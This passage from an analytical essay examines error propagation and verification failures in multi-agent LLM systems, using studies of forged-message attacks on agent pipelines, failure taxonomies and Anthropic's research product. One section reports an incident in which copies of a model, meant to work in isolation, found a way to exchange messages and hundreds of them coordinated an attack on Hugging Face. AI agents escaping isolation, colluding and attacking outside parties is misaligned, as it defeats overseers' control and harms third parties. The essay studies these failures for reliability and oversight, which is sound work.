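The same paper tests the four attacks on a pipeline of ten agents, including a reviewer, a critic and a validator. Even with these checks, the pipeline recovered from a successful attack at most 22% of the time. Bappy and colleagues conclude that the structure of the pipeline, not the model, determines whether an attack succeeds. Their case for this is weak because their supporting equation leaves out the model by assumption and their description of the experiment is inconsistent. Running 20 tasks with three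 versions of four attacks on three models would make 720 runs, but the paper reports 1,080. Wang and Mannby's controlled tests are also evidence against the conclusion, since replacing a weak subagent with a stronger one almost eliminated failures from some forgeries.

### Checks that miss the error

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, looked at a wider range of systems. They collected 1,642 traces from seven frameworks for building groups of agents, with failure rates between 41% and 86.7%. From 150 of the traces they developed a list of 14 kinds of failure, three of which concern verification:

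- agents stopped before the work was finished (6.2% of failures);
- they checked the result incompletely or not at all (8.2%);
- they checked it incorrectly (9.1%).

Together these make up 23.5% of the recorded failures. Many of the checks that did take place were superficial. In the transit tree, such a check might confirm only that the construction node had returned a dollar amount, so $900 million would pass as readily as $1.9 billion.

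The share of failures that better checking would prevent could be higher or lower than 23.5%. It could be higher because a good check can also catch mistakes that began elsewhere, such as a misread instruction, and lower because some of the missing checks might not have caught the error. Cemri and colleagues tested the effect of checking more directly by adding a check to one system, which brought a gain of 15.6%.

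The labels are too uncertain to justify reporting the percentages to a decimal place. Three annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), but on only 15 traces. OpenAI's o1 then labeled the full set, with a kappa of 0.77 against human labels. When Deshpande and colleagues asked o1 to find errors in the GAIA traces, it scored about 1% for getting both the type and the location right, and the best model they tried scored only 18%. Their task was harder, because a model had to locate every error in a very long log, but the result is still a reason not to read much into a difference such as 8.2% against 9.1%.

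### What one developer found

Anthropic says that "errors compound" in its research product, but the errors it describes build up mainly over time rather than from level to level. Many of an agent's tool calls depend on earlier ones, so one failed step can send the agent in a completely different direction. The system therefore saves progress at checkpoints, retries failed calls and resumes from the point of failure. Telling an agent that a tool was failing and letting it adapt also worked surprisingly well.

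Other failures came from how the lead agent split the task. Early versions gave subagents short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage." One subagent studied the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. All three could have answered accurately and still left the lead agent with duplicated work and gaps. Fixed values of ε and s don't account for such errors, or for the splitting problems in human teams. Anthropic now has the lead agent give each subagent a goal, an output format, suggested sources and clear limits.

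Human testers noticed that Anthropic's early agents consistently chose websites written to rank highly in search engines over more authoritative sources. Because the error was systematic, a vote among subagents would probably have repeated it. Anthropic reduced the error by adding advice about source quality to the prompts.

The product also avoids losing some of the information that is lost when one agent summarizes another's work. Subagents can save their results as files and send the lead agent a short reference, which Anthropic recommends to reduce the "game of telephone." These references resemble the pointers in meta-execution, but they are meant to preserve the full result for anyone who needs it rather than to limit what an agent reads.

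On an internal Anthropic test, a group with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of splitting the work, because Anthropic's groups typically use nearly four times as many tokens as single agents. On another test of web research, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Kim and colleagues found no such consistent advantage for groups when they compared them with single agents at similar budgets. Some of Wang and Mannby's forgeries also exploited the arrangement of a strong lead agent with weaker subagents. Anthropic describes the problems its engineers met but doesn't report how often they occurred.

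### Whether copies misbehave independently

The poor choice of websites shows that agents can share an honest bias. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 provides some evidence about shared misconduct. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks and intended each to work in isolation. METR found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to exchange messages and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents did not form a decomposition tree, because nobody had divided a question among them and no root combined their answers. The incident is still relevant because about 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal model.

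Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. A high rate alone doesn't prove that they influenced one another, since copies acting independently, each with a 90% chance of joining, would produce the same result. The timing is better evidence of influence, because hundreds of agents dropped other work on the same day, after some of them had shared a discovery. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent.

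The agents also ran on the same model, and many were in the same situation because their tasks were impossible to complete as instructed. The record isn't enough to separate these causes from the effect of the messages. That would require placing copies of the model in the same situation with no way to communicate. The copies may have been responding to a shared cue, but the incident doesn't establish that they were.

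The 700 agents that misbehaved were about 58% of those that used the message board, but at most 3.5% of those launched, assuming that "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. METR studied only agents that used the board, so its data don't show what the others would have done if they had found it.

A rate this high is a problem for redundancy even if the agents decided independently, because a majority vote among such copies would nearly always favor the attack. The incident also shows that copies meant to be isolated may not stay isolated.

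### What logs leave out

A collection of failed runs can make errors seem to spread more easily than they do. Suppose subagents return 1,000 wrong answers and 100 of them mislead the lead agents, so s is 0.1. Researchers who examine only the failed runs will see those 100, all of which reached the root, but not the 900 that a lead agent corrected or ignored, so they will estimate s as 1. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a newer classification of failures, acknowledges that it doesn't capture every problem in runs that end correctly.

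Logs also have no control group. If an orchestrator accepts an unchecked answer and the run fails, nobody can tell from the log whether a check would have prevented the failure. Cemri and colleagues had to change a system and run it again to learn what an extra check would do.

The base rate is unknown as well. The public traces come from benchmarks, and some of the agents worked under constraints that made errors more likely. Developers have records of ordinary use, but they choose what to publish, and users may never notice a plausible wrong answer. Estimating s from a working product would require checking a random sample of subanswers, including those from runs that nobody complained about. Anthropic monitors how its agents make decisions and interact but, to protect users' privacy, not the contents of individual conversations. Such monitoring could show that a lead agent relied on a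 particular subagent, but not whether the subagent was right.
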